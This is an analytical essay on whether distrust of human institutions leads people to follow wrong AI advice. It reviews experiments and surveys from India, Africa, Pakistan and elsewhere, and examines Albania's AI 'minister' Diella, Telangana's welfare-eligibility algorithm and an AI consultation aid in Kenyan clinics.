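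One participant's account shows that such loyalty depends little on believing the system is fair. This borrower praised the app because it "does not see caste or religion or skin color", and said that it helped when everyone else had abandoned them. But the borrower, who identified as dark-skinned, also talked about using photo software to lighten their face in case the app's facial recognition worked badly on them. The borrower seems to have relied on the app out of need, and to have come up with the praise afterwards.

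The two Indian studies are not independent confirmation of each other, because Nithya Sambasivan was an author of both and Ramesh carried out the second during an internship at Google. The researchers recruited people who had used loan apps, and some were delighted to take part because they wanted to express their gratitude to the lenders. People who had looked at the apps and decided against them would have described them differently. The interviews therefore show that self-blame happens, and how, but not that most Indian borrowers respond this way.

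### When people trust the human more

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with quite different results. The researchers recruited 302 people in India and 351 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Participants operated simulated drones to save people in a rescue or limit deaths in a terrorist attack. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options, which differed in how many people each might save and how likely it was to save anyone. Each participant made four decisions with help from an AI expert and four with help from a human expert.

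Afterwards, participants rated both experts on capacity (how reliable and capable they were) and morality (how sincere and ethical they were). The table gives the average scores implied by the paper's regression, before adjusting for differences between participants.

| Participants and type of trust | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| India, capacity | 5.22 | 5.46 |
| India, morality | 4.99 | 5.64 |
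| OECD, capacity | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| OECD, morality | 4.35 | 4.98 |

The Indian participants gave the human higher scores on both, although the difference in capacity was small and the paper elsewhere describes them as seeing the two experts as equally capable. The OECD participants, by contrast, thought the AI was more capable than the human. These results fit poorly with the view that Indians generally hold AI in awe.

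The two samples also differed on blame. On a seven-point scale of responsibility for the outcome, the Indian participants gave the AI 4.49, its programmers 4.87 and its sellers 4.72, while the OECD participants gave them 2.60, 3.56 and 3.62. So the Indian participants were more willing than those in richer countries to hold an AI's makers responsible, whereas the borrowers in the interviews mostly excused the makers.

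Part of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. Kapania and colleagues asked whether people would accept an AI's decision, and a person can accept it while trusting a human expert more. In the drone experiment, Indian participants trusted the human more but followed the AI's advice just as often, a little over half the time in both cases.

Several differences in design could explain the rest. The samples had little in common. Agrawal and colleagues' Indian participants were online workers, about three-quarters of them were men, and 81% had studied mathematics. They also played an operator who makes the final decision with an expert's help, while a loan applicant waits for somebody else's decision and badly wants approval. An operator has no reason to feel grateful to the system, which may be why these participants felt free to blame it.

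The most important difference is probably that the human expert in the simulation didn't ask for a bribe, make anyone come back tomorrow or care about anyone's caste. If Indians rely on AI because their officials are bad, they shouldn't particularly prefer it to a competent expert who is equally available, and in the experiment they didn't. The experiment and the interviews would then support each other. But Agrawal and colleagues didn't vary how good or honest the human was, so this explanation is still a guess. They also chose problems with no clearly correct answer, so following the advice in their experiment can't be counted as either overreliance or good sense.

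Respect for particular people also appears in rural India, where there are few doctors. For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, a state with some of India's poorest health outcomes. The workers were village women with basic medical training who went door to door, and none knew what artificial intelligence was. Each watched a short video in which a health worker uses a phone's camera and an AI app to diagnose pneumonia in a baby.

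Even so, 17 said they would trust the app, although they had learned from the video that it sometimes made mistakes. One woman had said earlier that she couldn't see how an app could diagnose a child at all, but she reasoned, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Six would accept the app's diagnosis over their own if the two conflicted. This trust seems to come more from the third of Kapania and colleagues' sources, a belief that machines measure things better than people do by hand. Nothing in these answers suggests distrust of people.

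Nineteen of the 21 workers said that patients would trust them over the app if the two disagreed. They said they had earned this trust over years of turning up, touching the child and talking to the parents. They may have overestimated patients' trust, and the researchers didn't ask any patients. But if they are right, people in a village with a failing health system can still trust the health workers who visit them. People's distrust of "institutions" may then be a poor guide to whether they would prefer an AI to the person it would replace.

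The workers' confidence in themselves could itself be a problem. Fifteen thought they would know from experience when the app was wrong, and would then repeat the test until the result matched their judgment. Only one considered that she might miss a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a baby has pneumonia, the app detects it in 80% of scans, and its errors are independent from one scan to the next. A worker who is sure the baby is fine and scans it up to three times has about a 49% chance of getting the false all-clear she expects. She would be relying on the app too little, but the parents might be relying on it too much, since workers also expected families to take a diagnosis more seriously if they saw the machine. Three workers said that if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them, they wouldn't tell patients.

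Okolo and colleagues doubt that the workers would be so bold in practice, and think they would be more likely to accept what the app told them. *ASHABot* (2024), a later field study of a chatbot for Indian community health workers, gives this some support. It found that workers treated the chatbot as an authoritative source, while their supervisors worried about the extra work and about who would be accountable.

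Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with AI or studied it. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 (68%) trusted AI used by their local doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 (35%) who had moved to other continents. Trust in whoever uses the AI may also explain this odd difference.

Under the substitution account, the simple explanation is that people with better hospitals need AI less. Amugongo and colleagues offer two others. Emigrants may know more about racial bias in medical data, and a "local doctor" at home may be someone the respondent has known for years. If the second is right, people trusted the AI because they trusted the doctor, which is the transfer account applied to trust instead of distrust. Respondents also trusted AI less where governments, employers or banks would use it on personal data, which fits the transfer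 account too.

Their answers make it unclear what people mean when they tell an interviewer that they trust an AI. Many described trust as a belief that someone has good intentions and will do their best, even if the result is disappointing. A person who uses the word this way could trust a hospital's AI while expecting it to make many errors, and might check its answers carefully. Common translations of "trust" also differ in meaning. The Yoruba word "gbekele" is closer to dependability, while the Tswana "tshepa" is closer to an expectation that others will behave responsibly. 90% of these respondents had degrees and most had links to workshops on trust in AI, so their definitions may be more careful than most people's.

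### Doctors who are distant, costly or rushed

Chatbots have since given patients a way to ask for medical advice without a health worker or a doctor. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that 32% of US adults polled in March 2026 by KFF, a health research organisation, said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF poll, people with lower incomes were more likely to give cost and access as reasons for turning to AI or social media.

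A commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concludes from the growing use of AI chatbots for health advice that patients turn to them because of failures in access to care rather than because they like the technology. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises the argument. But patients can face high costs or poor access without distrusting doctors.

Many users have already seen a doctor. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, written for the Pew Research Center, Yam (2026) reports that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves, while others want to learn more about lab results or information they may have received from a doctor. Nearly all of them found the answers helpful. This doesn't show that the answers were correct, since patients who could reliably judge them would have had less reason to ask.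 Patients who fared badly are also hard to find in such surveys. Tanatarova reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him.

One case from China shows why a patient with a good doctor may still rely heavily on a chatbot. Online Journalism Awards' *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek* describes an article by reporter Viola Zhou about her mother, a 57-year-old with a transplanted kidney who lives in a small city. Every few months she makes a two-day journey to see her specialist in Hangzhou, who gives her five minutes if she is lucky. She began asking DeepSeek about her symptoms and treatment, and she can question it for as long as she wants.

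She still sees the specialist, so a survey that asked whom she consults would record both him and DeepSeek. She has no one to ask between visits, which is reason enough to use DeepSeek even if she thinks he is honest and competent. It also means that if DeepSeek gives her a wrong answer, months may pass before a doctor has five minutes to correct it.

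## Tests of whether people follow wrong advice from AI

To find overreliance, researchers need questions whose answers they know and an AI that sometimes gets them wrong. Viola Zhou's mother has asked DeepSeek many questions about her health, but nobody has checked which of its answers were wrong. We therefore can't tell whether she relies on it too much, because a patient who follows every answer does well if the answers are right. Surveys of trust in AI can't show overreliance either, nor can experiments on problems with no correct answer, such as the drone rescues that Agrawal and colleagues simulated.

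### Adopting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

With such questions, researchers can look for overreliance by counting how often people follow the AI's advice when it is wrong, and for underreliance by counting how often they reject it when it is right.

Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as following wrong advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

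Suppose that three people each answer 20 yes-or-no questions about land law with an AI's help, and that the AI is right on 10 of them and wrong on 10. (The answers are invented.)

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice adopted | Right advice rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0% | 18 of 20 |
| Bilal | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 40% | 10 of 20 |
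| Chitra | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 of 20 |

Amina and Bilal both follow the AI on 12 questions, so a study that recorded only how often they followed it would rate them as equally reliant. The weight of advice similarly gives Bilal and Chitra the same score, even though Chitra would do better if she doubted the AI more, while Bilal would gain nothing from following it less often unless he also learned to tell when it was wrong.

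The table doesn't account for people who agree with wrong advice without following it. A fourth person who never reads the advice and answers 70% of the questions correctly will still agree with the AI on about 7 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones, so she will seem to have followed 30% of the wrong advice. Researchers can correct for this by asking for an answer before they show the advice, or by giving the same questions to people who get no advice.

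An experiment comes closest to showing overreliance when participants could easily have done better by using their own judgement or another source. Following wrong advice is not overreliance if checking it would not have been worthwhile, as might be true for the trader.

### Judging faces with worthless guidance

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people online whether each of 80 faces belonged to a real person or was an AI-made image. Every face came with a prediction, which some participants thought came from an AI and the others thought came from humans. The predictions were right for exactly half of the faces, so the best strategy was to ignore them. Participants didn't know this, and received £5 whatever their score.

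Participants agreed with the AI on 30.5 of the 40 faces it got right and 17.9 of the 40 it got wrong (about 45%). For the human predictions, the figures were 30.2 and 16.7 (about 42%). Overall agreement did not differ significantly between AI and human predictions.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. Much of that pattern would appear even if nobody had read the guidance, because people who judge faces better than chance will agree with right predictions more often than wrong ones. In an earlier study without guidance, people judged faces correctly 67% of the time. At that rate, participants who ignored the predictions would have agreed with an average of 26.8 of the 40 right ones and 13.2 of the 40 wrong ones. The actual averages across both sources were 30.3 and 17.3.

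Pearson and colleagues didn't ask participants for an answer before showing the guidance, so their data can't settle how sensibly participants used it. On the figures above, right guidance corrected about 27% of the judgements that would have been mistaken (3.5 of 13.2), and wrong guidance spoiled about 15% of those that would have been correct (4.1 of 26.8), which suggests fairly sensible use. If the baseline is instead the average accuracy the paper gives for the particular faces it used (about 71%), right guidance corrected 16% of mistakes and wrong guidance spoiled 20% of correct judgements, which suggests the opposite.

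Their results on attitudes bear more directly on the substitution account. Participants filled in a questionnaire about AI, with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Among those given AI guidance, participants who rejected the negative statements were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The paper measures this ability with d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart and about 3 for someone who nearly always can. This group averaged 0.87, and each extra point of favourable attitude on the five-point scale was associated with a d′ 0.19 lower. Among participants given human guidance, attitudes to AI had no significant relation to performance.

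The most likely reason is that people who were less wary of AI followed more of its wrong predictions, but Pearson and colleagues didn't test that step directly. Also, a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Agreeing with the positive statements about AI made no difference, so a lack of suspicion may matter more than enthusiasm.

The researchers also measured how readily participants trusted other people, using statements about new acquaintances and people in general. Their scores had no significant relation to how well they told the faces apart. If distrust of humans made people accept whatever an AI told them, the distrustful participants should have done worse with AI guidance, and Pearson and colleagues report no such pattern. But someone who is slow to trust a new neighbour may still trust the courts, so the scale is a poor measure of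 trust in institutions.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recorded people's answers before giving them advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

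Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to change their answers most often, because they would know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The table shows how the estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI changes as each measure of a respondent's background in AI rises.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
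|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but its top end is based on few people, since only 25 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but switching can be reasonable. Respondents identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by deferring to an adviser with extensive training. Respondents who got every practice round wrong had more reason to switch than those who got every round right, and they did so more often, after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions compared with 18%.

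An analysis of accuracy in the paper's appendix is more informative. Among people with low practice scores and little background in AI, only around half of the switches that changed whether an answer was correct went from wrong to right, about what random switching would have produced. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. Knowledge of AI thus seems to have helped people recognise which advice to take.

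*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 249 participants solved logic problems with an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little, and those who underestimated themselves used it more appropriately. The loan applicants in India who blamed themselves for an app's refusals might therefore follow advice quite sensibly in a task that showed them the right answer, but nobody has tested them on such a task.

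In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people who trusted AI least also switched least, and whether the AI had finished its training made little difference to them. People with above-average trust switched noticeably more when it had. The regression coefficient for sentiment towards AI is negative, however, which seems hard to reconcile with this pattern. If distrust of a government carries over to AI, as in the transfer account, distrustful citizens may ignore good evidence that a particular system works.

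The experiment also varied the quality of the human adviser, which few tests with wrong advice do. Respondents switched more often on the human's advice when both advisers had extensive training, but more often on the AI's when both were still in training. Inexperience seems to have reduced people's reliance on the human more than on the AI, which fits the weaker form of the substitution account. However, the main analysis combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether people adopted more of the AI's errors when the human was less competent.

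Kahn and colleagues later compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to rely on the advice. They had studied military technology and AI, but they had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey, so Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training made the difference. Cadets may well also trust the army more than other young people do, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that trust from the effect of their education.

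### Advice that confirms what people already believe

Officials who use AI to make decisions about other people can also follow its wrong advice. In two experiments on public administration, researchers gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who thought an algorithm had made the prediction did not defer to it more than participants who thought a human expert had made it.

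The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The average rate at which people follow advice would not show this, because the same person may accept wrong advice about one teacher and reject it about another.

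*'Just like I thought'* reports a similar experiment with Dutch police officers, who received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who work this way will catch some of the system's errors, but they will also overrule it when it is right and their own judgement is prejudiced.

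A biased official limits how much citizens gain from an AI that only advises him. He may follow its advice when it matches his prejudice and ignore it when it doesn't, and he can then blame the software for the decisions it supported.

Citizens who distrust officials might follow AI selectively too. A farmer who believes that the land registry cheats people may readily accept a chatbot's false claim that someone has altered his title, but doubt its correct answer that the record is in order. Distrust would then change which errors he accepts, even if it didn't change how many. The experiments described here didn't test this, but researchers could easily do so with an AI that made some errors in the registry's favour and others against it.

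### Doctors with flawed advice from ChatGPT

The clearest test in a poorer country took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians from several medical institutions. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

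Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), graders would award points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the physician's final choice and sensible next steps.

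| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate what the errors did. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they lost about 28 points on the three with them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* puts the share of participants who consulted ChatGPT at about 70% in both groups. If the others lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it was nearer 40 points. (Both calculations are rough, since flawed advice on one case could also have taken time away from the next.)

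Optional use and 20 hours of training evidently did not protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because everyone had taken it. With an average of 12.5 minutes per case, physicians could check ChatGPT's answers only by using up limited time, so some may have made a defensible choice to accept a plausible answer. And because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice in one group with the benefit of right advice in the other. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another Pakistani trial, with 60 trained physicians, tests a separate question: whether access to a language model improves diagnosis.

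Results from other clinicians suggest that wrong advice from AI reduces accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

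Nobody had given these radiologists a reason to distrust human experts, and their main alternative to the AI was their own judgment. They followed its errors because it had seemed reliable, and perhaps because agreeing was easier. So if people in a country with corrupt institutions often followed wrong AI advice, that would be little evidence that corruption was the cause, because people often follow wrong advice without it. The Pakistani trial did not compare its doctors with doctors elsewhere, and it had no group that received equally flawed advice from a senior colleague.

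### The missing link between distrust and error

None of these studies tests whether people who distrust institutions follow wrong advice from AI more often. There is therefore no direct evidence for the central step in the argument, that distrusting a court or hospital leads people to accept an AI's mistakes.

Researchers have tested parts of the idea that distrust of human institutions leads people to follow wrong advice from AI. Lee and Rich measured mistrust of the medical system, but their participants never received a wrong diagnosis. Pearson and colleagues gave people many wrong predictions but asked only about trust in other people, not in institutions. Horowitz and Kahn varied the human adviser's training but not the adviser's honesty. The Pakistani researchers measured how much worse physicians did with flawed advice, but did not report what the physicians thought of their hospitals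 or government.

Rice and Wu found that people with less trust in institutions were less likely to call AI good for society. Pearson and colleagues found that people who were warier of AI did better when its guidance was unreliable. Together, these findings suggest that people who distrust institutions would follow wrong advice slightly less often, not more. That inference is weak because both associations are modest and come from different samples, and distrustful people could still be easier to mislead for some other reason. But there is even less evidence that they would follow wrong advice more often.

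Bad institutions could increase error even among people who trust them. They can make an AI's answers harder to check, as the trader's bank would by not publishing its rules, and they can leave officials unaccountable. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research showing that people display less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. A clerk whom nobody holds to account has less reason to question a screening program, even if he trusts his superiors. An experiment has to separate these effects from those of distrust, or researchers will wrongly attribute them to distrust.

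### An experiment that would test the link

Researchers could recruit people who often deal with public offices and, at least a week before the test, ask them how much they trust the courts, the police and local officials. The gap makes participants less likely to guess the purpose of the study. Lee and Rich left a similar gap between measuring mistrust and presenting their scenario.

Each participant would then answer 20 questions about which public benefits various households can claim, and earn money for each correct answer. She would give her own answer first, then choose to ask either a human adviser or an AI. The AI would be right on 16 questions and wrong on 4. She could also pay a small fee to look up the rule before giving her final answer.

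The researchers would randomly vary the human adviser. In one version he is honest and usually right, in another he is honest but often wrong, and in a third he knows the answer but demands part of the participant's winnings before giving it. Because he takes real money, the participant experiences corruption directly instead of reading about it. The researchers would also vary whether a ministry or an independent body runs the AI, while keeping its answers the same.

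If participants received advice only from the source they chose, the AI's advice would reach different kinds of people in each version. Someone who asks an AI even when the human is honest may simply like technology. The researchers could avoid this problem by recording everyone's choice but showing all participants the AI's answer on a random half of the questions, including two of the four where it is wrong. They would then compare how people treated the same wrong answers.

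The two accounts, and the two forms of the substitution account, predict different results.

| Prediction | Choice of the AI | Checks on its answers | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker substitution, when the human takes bribes | More often | No change | No change |
| Stronger substitution, when the human takes bribes | More often | Fewer | More |
| Transfer, when a ministry runs the AI and the participant distrusts it | Less often | More | Fewer, but she also rejects more right answers |

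The second row is the only one in which distrust makes people rely too much on the AI's answers. To confirm this, the researchers would also have to show that the extra checks were worth their price, which they can calculate because they set both the price and the error rate. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, each error costs a participant 100 rupees, and a check always catches it, then a check saves 20 rupees on average. Skipping it is therefore a mistake if it costs 5 rupees, but not if it costs 30.

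Researchers could make the rules harder to look up for some participants, which would show how much of the problem comes from the difficulty of checking. If people adopted many more wrong answers when the rules were hard to find, but no more when the adviser was corrupt, a government could reduce errors by publishing its rules, even if its citizens still distrusted it.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the medical trials. Suppose participants adopt 40% of the AI's wrong answers when the human is honest and 45% when he takes bribes. Researchers would need about 1,530 responses to wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each participant gave two such responses, each group would need somewhat more than 765 people, because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. Detecting an increase from 40% to 50% would take only about 195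 people per group. Researchers would also need to give everyone the correct answers at the end, since people who depend on these benefits could otherwise go home believing the AI's mistakes.

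## AI systems brought in to replace corrupt or scarce officials and professionals

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose between a human and an AI. When a government deploys an AI system, it usually makes that choice for them. A widow can lose her food ration because of a software error whether or not she trusts the software. Distrust of officials still matters, because it gives ministers a reason to buy the system and may make the remaining officials reluctant to overrule it.

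The three main cases below drew attention because they were scandals or successes, so they can't show how often such systems fail. But each one shows who held power once the system was in use, how people discovered its errors, and whether anyone had measured how well the officials or professionals were doing.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, in which private firms bid for government contracts. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times (2025).

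Albania's corruption problem was real. The Council of the EU's *Interim European Union Common Position* (2026), from Albania's EU membership negotiations, describes corruption as prevalent in most areas of public and business life and lists procurement among the sectors most at risk. Rama blamed family ties as well as greed. In Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report, he calls Albania "a country of cousins" where it is hard to be completely fair.

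Diella's actual work has been much more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people apply for documents and other services. This may prevent some bribery, since applicants no longer have to deal with a clerk. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot five months after its promotion, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own.

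In November 2026 the government was only about to start building the procurement system Diella is supposed to work in. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the government's Media and Information Agency, carries Rama's speech on the plan. Diella would use more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so firms would no longer have to collect paperwork before bidding. It would also supervise the technical specifications, spending limits and evaluation of bids. According to the page, humans will still make the decisions, so Diella would not award every tender on its own.

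The timetable is unclear. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, but according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (October 2026), it will start "within the autumn". The later date is more plausible because nobody had begun to build the system. Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

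Some people have credited Diella with work it had not started. Koha reports that in December 2025 experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Unless the translation garbled their view, it is hard to see what evidence they could have had.

Prime Minister Rama is formally in charge of Diella. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril quotes a decree in which he "assumes responsibility" for its establishment and functioning. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure, also answers to him.

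In December 2025, a court put senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, Diella, under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. More than €40 million in assets was under seizure orders. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

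Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even an AI that scored every bid perfectly would not have protected him. It would evaluate only the bids submitted and could not identify firms that were too frightened to compete or complain.

AKSHI also led the working group that wrote the terms of reference for the new procurement system, according to the European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026). AKSHI's leaders are suspected of rigging tenders, which the new system is supposed to stop. However, the World Bank approved the terms of reference, and nobody has shown that anything is wrong with them.

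Albanian law has allowed AI in procurement since March 2024. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, finds that the provisions are permissive but vague and don't make clear who is responsible. A firm that loses a contract after an AI scores its bid may therefore struggle to find out who has to answer its complaint. The government also plans to use AI to help manage those complaints.

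The best-known lawsuit over Diella is about the use of an actor's likeness. Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, says she licensed them for one year for the e-Albania chatbot and never agreed to their use for a minister. She is asking for €1 million, and the government denies misusing her likeness. Even if she wins, the government may only have to give Diella a different face.

In his November speech, Rama gave figures for procurement without the new system. In 2012, 31% of procedures were direct negotiations with no competition, compared with 2.4% in the most recent full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, most of the improvement came before Diella.

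But they measure only competition, and a rigged tender can still attract three bids if two of the bidders are in on the scheme or an official has written the specifications to suit one bidder. Without an estimate of how many tenders are rigged today, it will be difficult to tell whether Diella reduces the number.

### Food rations in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana went much further, using an algorithm on millions of people. India's subsidised food and other welfare schemes have long lost money to corrupt officials who divert benefits and to claimants who lie about their circumstances. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant at the state's IT department, said the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption" (*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana*, Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera, 2024).

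The replacement was Samagra Vedika, a system that the private company Posidex Technologies built in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, the state capital. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person. A family that owns a car, for example, can't receive subsidised food, so the system marks a family as ineligible if a member's profile lists a car.

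The databases lack a common identifier and often spell the same name differently, so Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, a technique for guessing which records belong to the same person. As Amnesty International (2024) explains, the software first discards pairs that clearly don't match and groups those that might. It then compares details such as names, addresses and dates of birth to estimate how likely each pair is to match, and clusters the records that seem to belong to one person.

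Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, lost her ration because of one of these guesses. Her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, didn't own a car, but the system matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The state cancelled her card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. She was still without rations in January 2024.

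Officials could have prevented this. The rules required them to consult the algorithm's prediction before deciding, but let them overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Bee says nobody visited her home, where 13 people share three rooms.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these, since the count starts two years before the state adopted it. The government at first called everyone it had removed a fraudulent claimant.

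The errors came to light because an activist, SQ Masood, went to court for the excluded families. On 27 April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the cancelled cards in person. According to The News Minute, the judges also demanded to know how the state had cancelled the cards and so deprived people of their right to free rations. They told officials to deal "expeditiously" with complaints from cardholders, Deccan Herald reported.

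The order covered about 1.9 million cards, and 491,899 people applied for verification. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. If they approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

The true share of wrongful cancellations could be higher or lower than 7.5%. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, which would make the figure too high for cancelled cards in general. But the officials who rechecked applications could also make mistakes. When Bee traced the car's real owner, officials admitted the error but still refused her, saying her family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue.

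The state had said that cars and houses were wrongly tagged in less than 5% of all cases. That figure can't be compared directly with the 7.5%, because the two have different denominators. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 families deserve rations and 100 don't. A system that wrongly tags 5% of the deserving families cuts off 45 of them. If it also catches 90 of the others, it cancels 135 cards, and a third of those cancellations are wrong. Errors that are rare across the whole population can therefore make up a large share of the cancellations, especially where few people cheat.

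Ranjan also said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. This is the closest figure to a human baseline in this case, but it counts only the spurious applications that each method caught, not the honest families that each turned away or the bribes that officials collected under the old method.

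So nobody can say whether the algorithm treated the poor worse than corrupt officials had. But it didn't end corruption in the food scheme, because checking who is eligible doesn't stop grain from being diverted before it reaches them. Maher Bee, another woman wrongly listed as having a car, said her family pays 10 rupees a kilogramme, instead of 3, for subsidised rice that dealers have siphoned off.

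She applied for a card in 2018 and was rejected in 2021. In November 2023, Telangana's High Court found her eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. The state then used the same technology to decide who would get the new cards.

Other states have built similar systems. The Reporters' Collective reported that thousands of people in Haryana lost their pensions because a database wrongly listed them as dead.

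### An AI consultation aid in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI because its clinicians miss problems when they see patients with almost any complaint and have little time or specialist support. Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow if it has advice she may want to read, and red if it finds a possible safety problem, which she has to look at before moving on. She can still disagree with the tool and makes the final decision.

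*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians who had AI Consult, a decision support tool, with clinicians who worked without it, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians graded a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

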